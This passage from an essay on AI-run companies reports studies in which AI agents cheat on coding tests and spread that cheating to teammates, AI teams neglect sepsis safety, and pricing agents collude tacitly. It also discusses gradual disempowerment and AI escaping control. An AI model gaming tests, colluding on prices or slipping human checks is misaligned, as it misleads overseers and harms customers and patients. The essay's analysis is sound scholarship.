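Hadfield and Koh warn that when firms copy one agent many times, its mistakes may not cancel out as independent mistakes do. Suppose that each of the insurer's ten offices has its own human manager, who has a 10% chance of adopting the bad rule, and that an office which adopts it wrongly refuses 500 claims before someone corrects it. On average, one office will adopt the rule, so we should expect 500 wrong refusals. Now suppose that copies of one AI system run all ten offices at the same pace, and that the system has a 10% chance of adopting the rule everywhere. We should still expect 500 wrong refusals, because there is a 10% chance that the ten offices will wrongly refuse 5,000 claims between them.

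Copying therefore makes failures rarer but larger in this example, without increasing the average harm. With separate managers, there is a 65% chance that at least one office goes wrong, but only one chance in ten billion that all of them do. With copies, there is a 10% chance that all of them go wrong and a 90% chance that none does.

Human managers aren't very independent of one another, because they share a head office, a rulebook and a bonus scheme. Between 2002 and 2016, branch staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. This happened in many places at once because the bank had given them all sales targets that were very hard to meet honestly. The relevant comparison is therefore between AI systems that share almost everything and people who share a good deal.

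AI agents can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Most agents had to solve a programming problem whose automatic tests included one that no correct answer could pass. The instructions told them not to cheat on the tests, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete it. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the record marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

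Catching cheats didn't stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each, one agent was planted to cheat and every agent could see the work of six neighbours. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. In those where they posted warnings, it stayed at 12%. Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards. In teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat wasn't marked as accepted in the record, compared with 82% if it was.

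If an AI agent at one of the insurer's offices found it could meet its savings target by refusing valid claims, and the company's records counted this as a success, agents at the other offices might do the same. An inspector who corrected one office could arrive too late to protect customers of the other nine. But in most of the experiments the researcher planted the first cheat, and all the tasks were programming problems. The experiments also had no human comparison group, and the conduct of Wells Fargo's staff suggests that people wouldn't have behaved perfectly either.

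The results also depended heavily on the model. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. If a firm ran ten offices on copies of an honest model, all ten would be honest, at least on this kind of task.

However, a model that behaves well alone may not behave well in a team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic models to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. In some runs a single agent wrote the software, and in others a team of nine did, with a project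 manager and eight programmers all using the same model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and five points or less for the remaining two. Mythos Preview's performance in this team was a poor guide to its performance in another. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, it had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points.

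The programmers in the sepsis teams tended to stick to their own parts of the job. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less of the gap in the news task. Group chats and reviews by other agents didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety and have the project manager write a safety document for everyone. Thompson's advice for human organisations is very similar. He would give named people the job of watching for flaws.

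Srinivasan and colleagues compared teams of AI agents with single agents, not with teams of people, so we can't conclude from their results that an AI-run insurer would be more careless than a human-run one. The results are evidence against Patel's suggestion that a company of copies would run like a single mind, though Patel had much more advanced systems in mind, which may do better. Until they do, a regulator who tests one copy of an AI manager will learn less than it hopes about a company that runs a thousand copies.

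### Prices that rise together

Copying can also matter when separate companies use similar systems. Competing shops have a reason to undercut each other, which keeps prices down. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple learning programs can learn to set higher prices in simulated markets without communicating or being told to collude. There is also some evidence from real markets. As Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them.

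Sara Fish and colleagues found that language models can behave in the same way, and Keppo and colleagues tested how much this depends on the sellers being alike. Two identical agents with long-term goals set prices about 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when one of them cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival's past prices. With three identical sellers, prices were 36% above the competitive level, but with five they were only 3% above it. Not every difference between sellers helped customers. When a large model was paired with a smaller one, the large model led, the small one followed, and prices stayed 21% above the competitive level.

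How a company sets up its AI system also matters. In Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues' *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), agents that saw the full history of their rivals' prices and chose a new price every period could keep prices high. Agents that received summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing only occasionally moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. So a regulator can't tell whether customers will overpay just by examining the model and its instructions.

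The best-known legal cases concern RealPage, a Texas company whose software suggests rents to landlords. The US Justice Department alleged that the software used confidential information from competing landlords and included features that discouraged rent cuts. One landlord told RealPage that it had raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software, according to a complaint that ProPublica describes. RealPage settled with the department without admitting wrongdoing. In October 2026, a federal court approved settlements in a separate lawsuit that will pay renters nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Other claims are still open, including one by the District of Columbia, where a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

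People ran RealPage and the landlords' companies, so the evidence concerns shared software more than AI management. Newsday notes that landlords didn't have to follow the software's suggestions. A human manager could think of the family in the flat and ask for less rent, though it isn't clear how often anyone did. If AI systems ran the landlords' companies, no person would routinely have that chance.

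### Repairing every copy at once

Uniformity also makes some problems easier to fix. RealPage's proposed settlement with the Justice Department required it to stop using competitors' confidential data to set rents, to train its models on such data only if it was at least a year old, and to remove or redesign the features that discouraged rent cuts. A change to the software can affect every landlord who uses it. If the landlords had agreed on rents in person, officials would have had to identify and stop each of them.

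The insurer would be easier to inspect for the same reason. An inspector could learn a good deal about all ten offices by giving one copy of its AI system 1,000 sample claims, whereas ten human managers might each be making a different mistake. Knight lost $460 million because its servers were not all alike, as the technician had not updated the eighth one.

But Knight's staff made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, so that the old program started running on those too. If a repair is faulty, applying it to every copy at once spreads the fault to all of them. A uniform mistake can also be harder to notice. If nine offices pay for a treatment and one refuses, somebody will probably ask why, but if all ten refuse, it looks like company policy.

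The pricing experiments give another reason to want variety, and Keppo and colleagues suggest that governments should encourage companies to use different algorithms. That advice concerns competing firms, but a single insurer could get some of the benefits of both approaches by trying each new rule at one office for two days and comparing the results with those of the other nine. At the faster pace, a bad rule would produce 1,000 wrong refusals instead of 10,000, and the insurer could still correct every office at once if it found a mistake later.

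### When more victims make things worse for each victim

If every wrong refusal is equally bad, 50,000 of them are ten times as bad as 5,000, whether an AI or a human runs the firm. But for some harms, the total damage grows faster than the number of victims. If AI-run firms are more likely to reach the scale where this happens, the average number of victims will understate the danger.

Suppose the insurer can afford to compensate 2,000 people. With ten independent managers, people would go uncompensated only if at least five offices adopted the bad rule, and the chance of five or more doing so is about one in 600. On average, fewer than one person would go uncompensated. With ten copies of one system, there is a 10% chance of 5,000 victims, 3,000 of whom would get nothing, so an average of 300 people would go uncompensated. The average number of wrong refusals is 500 in both cases, but copying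 leaves hundreds of times as many people without compensation on average.

This seems to me the best argument that scale matters beyond adding up the individual harms. But it is an argument for larger reserves, since the difference disappears if the insurer can afford to compensate 5,000 people. A human-run insurer that used one piece of software to decide every claim would need the same reserves.

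Delay can have a similar effect. If the insurer's staff can deal with 500 appeals a day, they will clear 5,000 in ten days and 50,000 in a hundred. A dialysis patient whose clinic won't treat her until the insurer pays might survive the shorter wait but not the longer one. If she dies, she dies from a mistake that the insurer could have corrected in time had there been fewer other victims. We don't need a new moral principle about scale to explain why this is worse, because she has lost her life and not just ten days' cover.

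Cases where nobody can intervene in time are harder. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires people to notice what is happening, decide what to do and do it, and they can lose control if they have too little time to react. On this definition, Knight's staff lost control of their trading for 45 minutes, although any of them could have pulled a plug if they had known which one. Chin and colleagues stress that this kind of failure doesn't require superintelligent machines and has long been possible.

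Suppose that 5,000 people lose their cover in a single morning, before anyone at the insurer could have noticed, and another 5,000 lose theirs over ten days while a supervisor ignores the figures. Neither group has suffered more. If anything, the second group has more to complain about, because somebody could have helped them and didn't. So the impossibility of intervening doesn't make a given harm worse, but it does remove the usual reason to expect a mistake to stop at 5,000. Whoever installed a system that could act faster than its supervisors could respond, with no automatic way to stop it, took a risk with other people's health that had no obvious upper limit.

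An automatic brake is often enough, as the five-second pause showed. It works less well when the damage is irreversible from the start, since a halt at the 5,000th refusal comes too late for a patient who died after the 50th. In those cases the insurer may have to slow the system down so that people can check each refusal before it takes effect. It can still approve valid claims in seconds, which is better for patients.

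## When an AI-run firm gradually buys companies and institutions

Suppose the company with the clinics and the insurer keeps growing, mostly in one town of 60,000 people. Over ten years it buys the local newspaper from an owner who wants to retire, and the firm that administers and invests the pensions of the town's public employees. The company then wins council contracts to run the water supply, the buses and the waiting list for public housing. It pays fair prices and bribes nobody. Some residents feel uneasy but find it hard to say what the company has done wrong.

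| What the company acquired | Who agreed | Who else depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis clinics | The previous owners | Patients with no other clinic in reach |
| Health insurer | Its shareholders | Policyholders, including many of the patients |
| Newspaper | Its owner | Readers, and anyone whose complaint needs publicity |
| Pension administrator | Its shareholders | Current and retired public employees |
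| Contracts for town services | The council | Every resident |

### An argument from lawful steps

There is a simple argument that nothing is amiss:

1. Each purchase was lawful, and both parties agreed to it.
2. If a purchase is lawful and both parties agree to it, nobody has a complaint about it.
3. If nobody has a complaint about any of the purchases, nobody has a complaint about the result.
4. Therefore, nobody has a complaint about the company's position in the town.

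Robert Nozick defended the principle behind this argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If a million basketball fans each choose to pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, he ends up much richer than they are, and Nozick thought none of them could complain. The argument has some force in the town too, because the newspaper's owner wanted to retire, and anyone who would have stopped him from selling owes him a reason.

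But Nozick thought that someone who owns a water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes once all the other holes have dried up, even if he acquired his properly. A company that owns the only dialysis clinics in a region is in much the same position. So even on Nozick's view, patients could object to some uses of that position, however the company acquired the clinics.

Monopoly law goes further and contradicts the third premise. Since 1914, American law has prohibited purchases that may substantially lessen competition, even when both parties want them. In 2023, the American authorities added in guidelines that they may examine a company's whole series of purchases. Evidence from the dialysis business supports doing so. The economist Thomas Wollmann found in 2020 that dialysis companies had bought many rivals in deals too small for the law to require a report, and that the authorities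 almost never challenged these deals. He estimated that patients' health suffered as a result.

But monopoly law would probably only stop the company from buying all the clinics. A newspaper doesn't compete with a waterworks, so a competition authority would have little reason to object to one company running both. American courts also tend to ask whether customers will pay more or get worse service, and a company that made the buses cheaper would easily pass that test.

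The second premise has a different weakness. A sale usually affects people besides the buyer and the seller. The patients didn't sell the clinics, and some residents voted against the councillors who signed the contracts. But their lack of consent can't be the whole objection. A café owner doesn't agree to lose half his customers to a new café either, and most of us think he has no right to stop it. We also need to know why depending on this company is worse than losing some customers.

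### Power that nobody can check

Philip Pettit would say that the company dominates the residents. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave can do as he likes, but only because the master allows it, and the master could change his mind at any time. Pettit thinks the slave is still unfree. Domination, in his sense, is being subject to a power that can interfere with you at will and that you cannot check, even if it never interferes.

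Before the company grew, a patient who noticed the missing nurses could have complained to the newspaper, which might have printed the story, or to the council, which might have demanded an inspection. Now the company owns the newspaper, and the council relies on the company for water. The company also owns the insurer, which would have had a financial reason to object to infections if it were still independent. But the company now pays for those infections itself, which gives it a new reason to hire nurses. Even if the company never suppresses a story or neglects a water pipe, the residents still have a complaint on Pettit's account, because they live as they do by the company's permission.

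Critics object that this view counts too many cases as domination. A few strong neighbours could gang up on almost anyone, yet we don't usually think of ourselves as our neighbours' slaves. Pettit can reply that the police and the courts would stop the neighbours, or at least punish them. The residents need something comparable, such as a regulator that can give the company orders and doesn't depend on it for anything.

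Pettit also thinks that only agents can dominate people. A drought can leave a town as badly off as a tyrant could, but it has no will to impose on anyone. If an AI-run company has no will either, the residents would depend on it but it wouldn't dominate them. It would be odd, though, if replacing the managers with software ended the domination. Unlike a drought, the system can treat residents better or worse depending on whether they get in its way. And if the owner or the developer can change the system's instructions, the residents are at that person's mercy.

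Elizabeth Anderson makes a related point about employers in *Private Government* (2017). She argues that a government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying, and that it is private if the people under it have no say in it. By that standard, many workplaces are private governments. Anderson answers the common reply that workers can leave by pointing out that Mussolini was a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. The company in the town can set rules for the water supply and the housing list and cut off people who break them. Most residents could sell their homes and move, but a dialysis patient can go only where a clinic has room for her.

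Courts have sometimes held the private owner of a town to the rules that bind governments. In the 1940s a shipbuilding company owned all of Chickasaw, Alabama, including the pavements. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, refused to stop handing out religious literature there, and the state courts convicted her of trespassing. In 1946 the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction, ruling that people in a company town have the same freedom of speech and religion as people anywhere else. Anderson wants people who live under private governments to have enforceable rights and a say in decisions, and a legislature could give residents both.

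The residents would have the same complaints if people ran the company, and human-run companies have taken control of much more than one town.

### A company that ruled Bengal

The English East India Company began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal charter to trade in Asia. In 1765, after the company won a war in India, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. The company kept collecting taxes during the famine of 1769 and 1770. Warren Hastings, who took charge of Bengal in 1772, reported that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, yet the company had raised more revenue in 1771 than in 1768. Some historians think he overstated the deaths, but they agree that the famine was a catastrophe. By 1803 the company had about 200,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army.

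Its rival, the Dutch East India Company, had an equally bad record. According to The Irish Times, the company slaughtered the population of the Banda Islands, who had resisted its demand that they trade with no one else.

These companies took much of what they had by force, so they don't test the argument from lawful steps. But they show that human management doesn't prevent a company from becoming a government, or ensure that it governs decently. Anyone who thinks AI management would make such an outcome worse has to explain why.

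### A company that needs nobody

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. The East India Company ruled mainly through Indian soldiers, and in 1857 tens of thousands of them mutinied. Britain crushed the rebellion, but the following year it took over the government of India from the company.

If the company in the town is human-run, it needs nurses, reporters, bus drivers and engineers, and any of them can refuse an order, go on strike or talk to an inspector. The public knows about Instagram's research on teenagers because an employee, Frances Haugen, copied thousands of pages of internal documents in 2021. If AI systems and robots did all the work, there would be no employees to do any of this. A bill before Argentina's Congress already defines an "automated company" as one that needs no employees for its ordinary operation, according to Pessarini (2026), in *Milei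 y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”*.

Workers often go along with wrongdoing. Most of the staff at Stafford Hospital carried on, and so did thousands of people at Wells Fargo. A company can also threaten its employees, so a company without any has lost one way of controlling the town. But employees can be a safeguard even if most of them aren't brave. If each of 500 employees had only a 1% chance of reporting a scandal, independently of the others, there would be a better than 99% chance that somebody did. With only five employees, the chance would be about 5%. Real employees don't act independently, since fear spreads through an office, but a company that needs hundreds of people to keep a secret still runs a much bigger risk of exposure than one that needs five.

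AI systems might also refuse. They did so less often than people in the dice-rolling experiments, but a developer could train later models to refuse more often and to report what they were asked to do. The town's protection would then depend on the developer's choices. If copies of one system do all the work, they will probably either all refuse or all comply.

Another worry is that AI managers don't die, so one could in principle pursue the same goal for a century. This matters less than it seems, because companies can also last that long. The East India Company lasted 274 years, but it changed managers many times, and a new manager can reverse a bad policy more easily than the person who introduced it. So far, AI managers have been replaced quickly. Project Vend gave its shop newer models within the year.

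AI managers also don't share our needs. In 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from the local river. General Motors stopped using this water at its engine plant that October because it was corroding the parts. Residents had to drink it for another year, with lead in it from the corroding pipes. The company lost its own reason to care about the water once it had found another supply for the plant. An AI-run company might likewise keep water only clean enough for machines. Managers who drank the same water as the residents would have a better reason to act, but many human managers don't drink it either. The East India Company's directors, for example, were in London, a voyage of several months from the famine.

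### Getting the waterworks back

People can put up with a bad council more easily if an election is coming, or with a bad contractor if the council can replace it. In 2018 the private operator of Britain's East Coast main line could no longer afford the payments it had promised the government. When the government took over the service, the trains kept running, largely because the drivers, guards and station staff moved to the new operator.

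If the council wanted to take back its waterworks, it would need people who knew how to run them, and after ten years of AI management most of the engineers might have retired or moved away. Installing another AI system would be easier than replacing 300 staff, and could perhaps be done overnight, but only if the council owned the records and control software or could get them from the company, which would have good reason to delay. A sensible council would secure its right to them in the contract, keep the term short, and pay a few engineers to run the works by hand for a week each year. These precautions cost money, and councillors will be tempted to stop paying for them when nothing has gone wrong for a while.

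Taking power back from a company can be very slow, even with no AI involved. Parliament passed its first major law to regulate the East India Company's rule in 1773, and didn't end that rule until 1858. Parliament's great advantage was that it renewed the company's charter for only 20 years at a time and could impose new terms at each renewal. In 1813 it ended the company's monopoly of trade with India, and in 1833 it stopped the company from trading at all.

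The residents' power to replace the company is a check on it. On Pettit's account, each purchase that makes the company harder to replace therefore increases its domination of the town, even if the buses get better every year.

### From one town to an economy

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes how companies everywhere could escape human control without anyone planning it. In the first version of the story, software starts by advising managers and ends up doing most of their work. Companies that let it make decisions do better than the rest, which then have to follow. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, because they can agree on deals faster than people can. Together they produce materials, machines, buildings and electricity, and eventually need nothing from outside. Critch calls this network the "production web".

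The web of companies sells people many cheap goods. The companies' directors can no longer tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for their basic needs and can't stop them. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

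In a second version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In a third, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries relax their rules to attract automated business, and stricter countries must follow or lose influence. Some people in this third version ask for a shutdown, but governments see no way to achieve one without a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on, and it doesn't much matter who leads. Similarly, if competition drives the process, repairing or closing one company won't stop it. Critch adds that lawyers would struggle to build a case against the companies, because American monopoly law is based on harm to consumers, who are getting bargains.

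Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had imagined something similar in 2016. A company that makes car batteries serves purposes outside business. Its workers have families to support, its shareholders are saving for old age, and its customers want to drive their children to school. If algorithms replaced the workers, automated banks replaced the shareholders, and the batteries all went into lorries supplying other automated companies, the accounts would still show growth, but nobody would benefit from it. Alexander called this an "ascended economy".

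*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea beyond companies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can fill these roles, one of the main pressures to treat people well disappears. The losses of human influence also reinforce one another, without any AI system having to rebel. In the town, the company could spend its profits on electing friendly councillors, who would renew its contracts, while its newspaper defended the arrangement as good for everybody.

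One objection is that people would still own the companies. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's A-corps must have identifiable human owners, and a defender of A-corps can add that humans would keep their votes and their power to regulate. If AI made the companies enormously profitable, the owners would be rich, and governments could tax them to support everyone else. Retired people already live in a similar way. Most do no paid work, yet they are among the most influential voters in many democracies.

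This is a good reply to Alexander, whose story needs human owners to disappear. It is hard to see why all of them would sell. But people can own a company without controlling it. Suppose the company, which also controls the town's water, now invests the pension fund of the town's public employees, and the fund holds 15% of the company's shares. The retired bus drivers get the income, but whoever invests the fund normally casts the votes. Company law usually stops a company from voting shares in itself, but Delaware's statute makes an exception for shares the company holds on behalf of others. The AI manager could therefore use the fund's votes to help elect the directors who are supposed to supervise it.

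The comparison with retired people is also weaker than it looks, because today's workers expect to retire and so have a reason to vote for generous pensions. Countries that live off oil may be a better guide to what happens when a government no longer needs its people's work. Many of them are dictatorships, but Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remains one. This suggests that good institutions can survive such wealth if they exist before it arrives. However, Norway's police, soldiers and civil servants are still Norwegians, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about a country where AI systems do those jobs too.

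Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who debated the production web with Critch, makes a different criticism. He argues that people whose AI systems are capable and really on their side can copy whatever makes other systems rich and powerful, so they needn't fall behind. If shareholders lose control of a production web, he says, it is because its AI systems aren't doing what the shareholders want, which is the problem alignment researchers are already working on. He may be right about the shareholders. It is less clear that solving this problem would help the dialysis patients, because they own no shares and the system that cut their nursing staff was doing what its owner had asked.

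### Why companies haven't destroyed the world

If powerful organisations with inhuman goals are so dangerous, we might wonder why ordinary companies haven't finished us off already. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, takes the standard argument that superhuman AI would be catastrophic and puts companies in the place of AI systems. Somewhat simplified, it goes like this:

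1. Companies pursue goals.
2. Their goals aren't quite human goals, and if a superhuman system pursues even slightly different goals, the results will probably be terrible.
3. Companies can do far more than any individual, so they will gradually gain enough power and resources to control the future.
4. Therefore, the future will probably be terrible.

As Grace says, companies cause real problems of this kind, but we don't generally think they will wipe us out. So either the argument is bad, or AI systems differ from companies in some way that is missing from it. Grace suggests that companies may be less dangerous because they consist of people, who can restrain them to some extent, or because they are not smart or coherent enough. Anyone who relies on one of these differences has to add it to the argument about AI and show that it holds.

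Whether a firm has people in it matters most here, since an AI-run firm might have none. If companies have been tolerable because their staff restrain them, Grace's comparison is reassuring only about human-run firms. But the East India Company makes that explanation hard to believe, because its many staff restrained it very little. Parliament and the soldiers' mutiny restrained it more. Perhaps companies are tolerable mainly because other organisations are strong enough to resist them. That could still be true of AI-run firms if courts and regulators kept up with them, which might mean using AI systems themselves.

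Human-run companies, their rivals and their regulators all rely on human intelligence, which an AI-run firm might surpass. Grace doubts that being smarter is enough to gain control, because money, allies and a good reputation also matter, and describes a world in which clever AI systems gain little power partly because they don't hold property, vote or get paid. An AI-run firm that owns property in its own name, with no human behind it, would remove the first and last of those obstacles. It still couldn't vote, but if LoPucki is right about American law, it could spend money on political campaigns.

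The last difference is coherence. A perfectly coherent agent would take any opportunity, however strange, to advance its goal. Grace thinks there may be little demand for such agents, and imagines AI systems that try to maximise Walmart's profits only as a person with that job would, without building technology to manipulate people's brains. This is a reason to doubt that an AI manager would plot to take over the world. But the company in the town never plotted anything, and its purchases of a newspaper and a pension business were ordinary for an ambitious company.

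### AI systems as descendants

Some people think we shouldn't mind so much if AI systems replaced us. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2023 that most fear of AI is really fear of the future. Every generation hands the world to its successors, who change it in ways their ancestors would have hated. Most people in 1700 would have been appalled by how we live, and they had no say in it. Hanson thinks we can regard AI systems that grow out of our culture as descendants of a kind. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the automation company Mechanize, has also compared gradual replacement by AI to the replacement of one generation by the next.

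This is a good answer to anyone who merely dislikes change, since the residents can't demand that the town stay the same forever. But people mostly lose power to their children by retiring or dying, whereas the residents are losing it to the company while they are still alive and intend to stay. Their position is closer to that of people in Bengal in 1765, who also came under new rulers within their own lifetimes. Hanson could correctly point out that a woman of ninety already depends on younger people for almost everything, but her vote still counts as much as theirs.

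The comparison also assumes that whoever inherits the world can experience it. It is some consolation that our descendants will enjoy being alive, but if AI systems have no experiences, a world that passed entirely to them would contain nobody to enjoy it. This objection fails if they do have experiences. We would then have to take their interests into account as well as our own, though they still wouldn't be entitled to rule the town without asking the people who live there.

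### Argentina's "non-human corporations"

President Milei wants Argentina to be the first country to allow companies with no people in them. He sent Congress a draft companies law in late May 2026, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026). In a Financial Times article in early June, he promised "non-human corporations", in which people could hold shares but wouldn't have to, and called limited liability "a precondition for their existence", as The Nerve reports. He also compared them to the Dutch East India Company, according to RealClearWorld's *Milei’s AI Gamble* (2026). Milei was referring to the company's invention of limited liability in 1602, but the company also killed, enslaved or drove out most of the people of the Banda Islands in 1621.

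Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper that legal personhood would give AI agents "a master key" to financial, economic and political systems. The Buenos Aires Times quotes his warning that a country might become "not a company-state, but an AI-state", whose people could be subject to non-human corporations. Like Hoel and Aguirre, he objected that nobody can imprison an AI system. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* gives the fullest account of Milei's answer. Milei accepted the point about prison but said that a system that valued its own survival or resources would fear bankruptcy, confiscation and dissolution. He added that people exploit loopholes too, and we don't abolish companies because of it. He thought that autonomous AI organisations might appear regardless of the law, and that recognising them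 would give governments clear powers to monitor them, seize their assets or close them down.

That last argument is the best of these, and it seems right for a small company. It works much less well for a company that runs a town's water, because a government that dissolves the company must immediately find someone else to run the pumps. Harari's "master key" also describes the danger better than his point about prison does. The company in the town gained its power by buying things, and legal personhood would let an AI system buy things without a human owner.

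Milei also cited Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* as a reason to expect AI systems to be cautious and predictable. The book is a strange choice, because in its last story machines manage the world's economy for everyone's benefit and quietly damage the careers of people who oppose them. One character concludes that humanity no longer has any say in its own future. The machines, like Pettit's slave master, are kind, but people have no way to check them.

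Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, told the Senate in June that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). He has also predicted that AI agents will account for 90% of the country's output within ten years, according to El Cronista. That forecast is extremely ambitious, but if it came true, Argentina's government would depend on AI-run companies for most of its revenue, much as some governments depend on oil. Dissolving those companies would then endanger its own budget.

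The bill may require more human involvement than the debate implied. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, cites legal analyses of the draft's most autonomous kind of company, a blockchain-based organisation. It would still need a human representative to sign some documents, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations when it was set up. Neither would necessarily have any control over what the company did afterwards.

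In August the government made a concession. Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that automated companies would need somebody responsible for them, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). She said she wanted to keep responsibility from vanishing and leaving a disaster behind. A separate bill in the lower house, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and has "human responsibility" in its title. Committees were still discussing the government's bill when Pessarini reported on it in late September. One of the critics she quotes, Oscar Soria of the think tank The Common Initiative, called legal personhood for autonomous AI irresponsible, dangerous and perhaps the last idea humanity would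 have.

Bullrich spoke of "human" control, but she also suggested that an automated company's management should include at least one *persona jurídica* (legal person) competent to control automated systems. Companies are legal persons, so unless the law's final wording requires a human being somewhere in the chain of control, one AI-run company could satisfy it by naming another.
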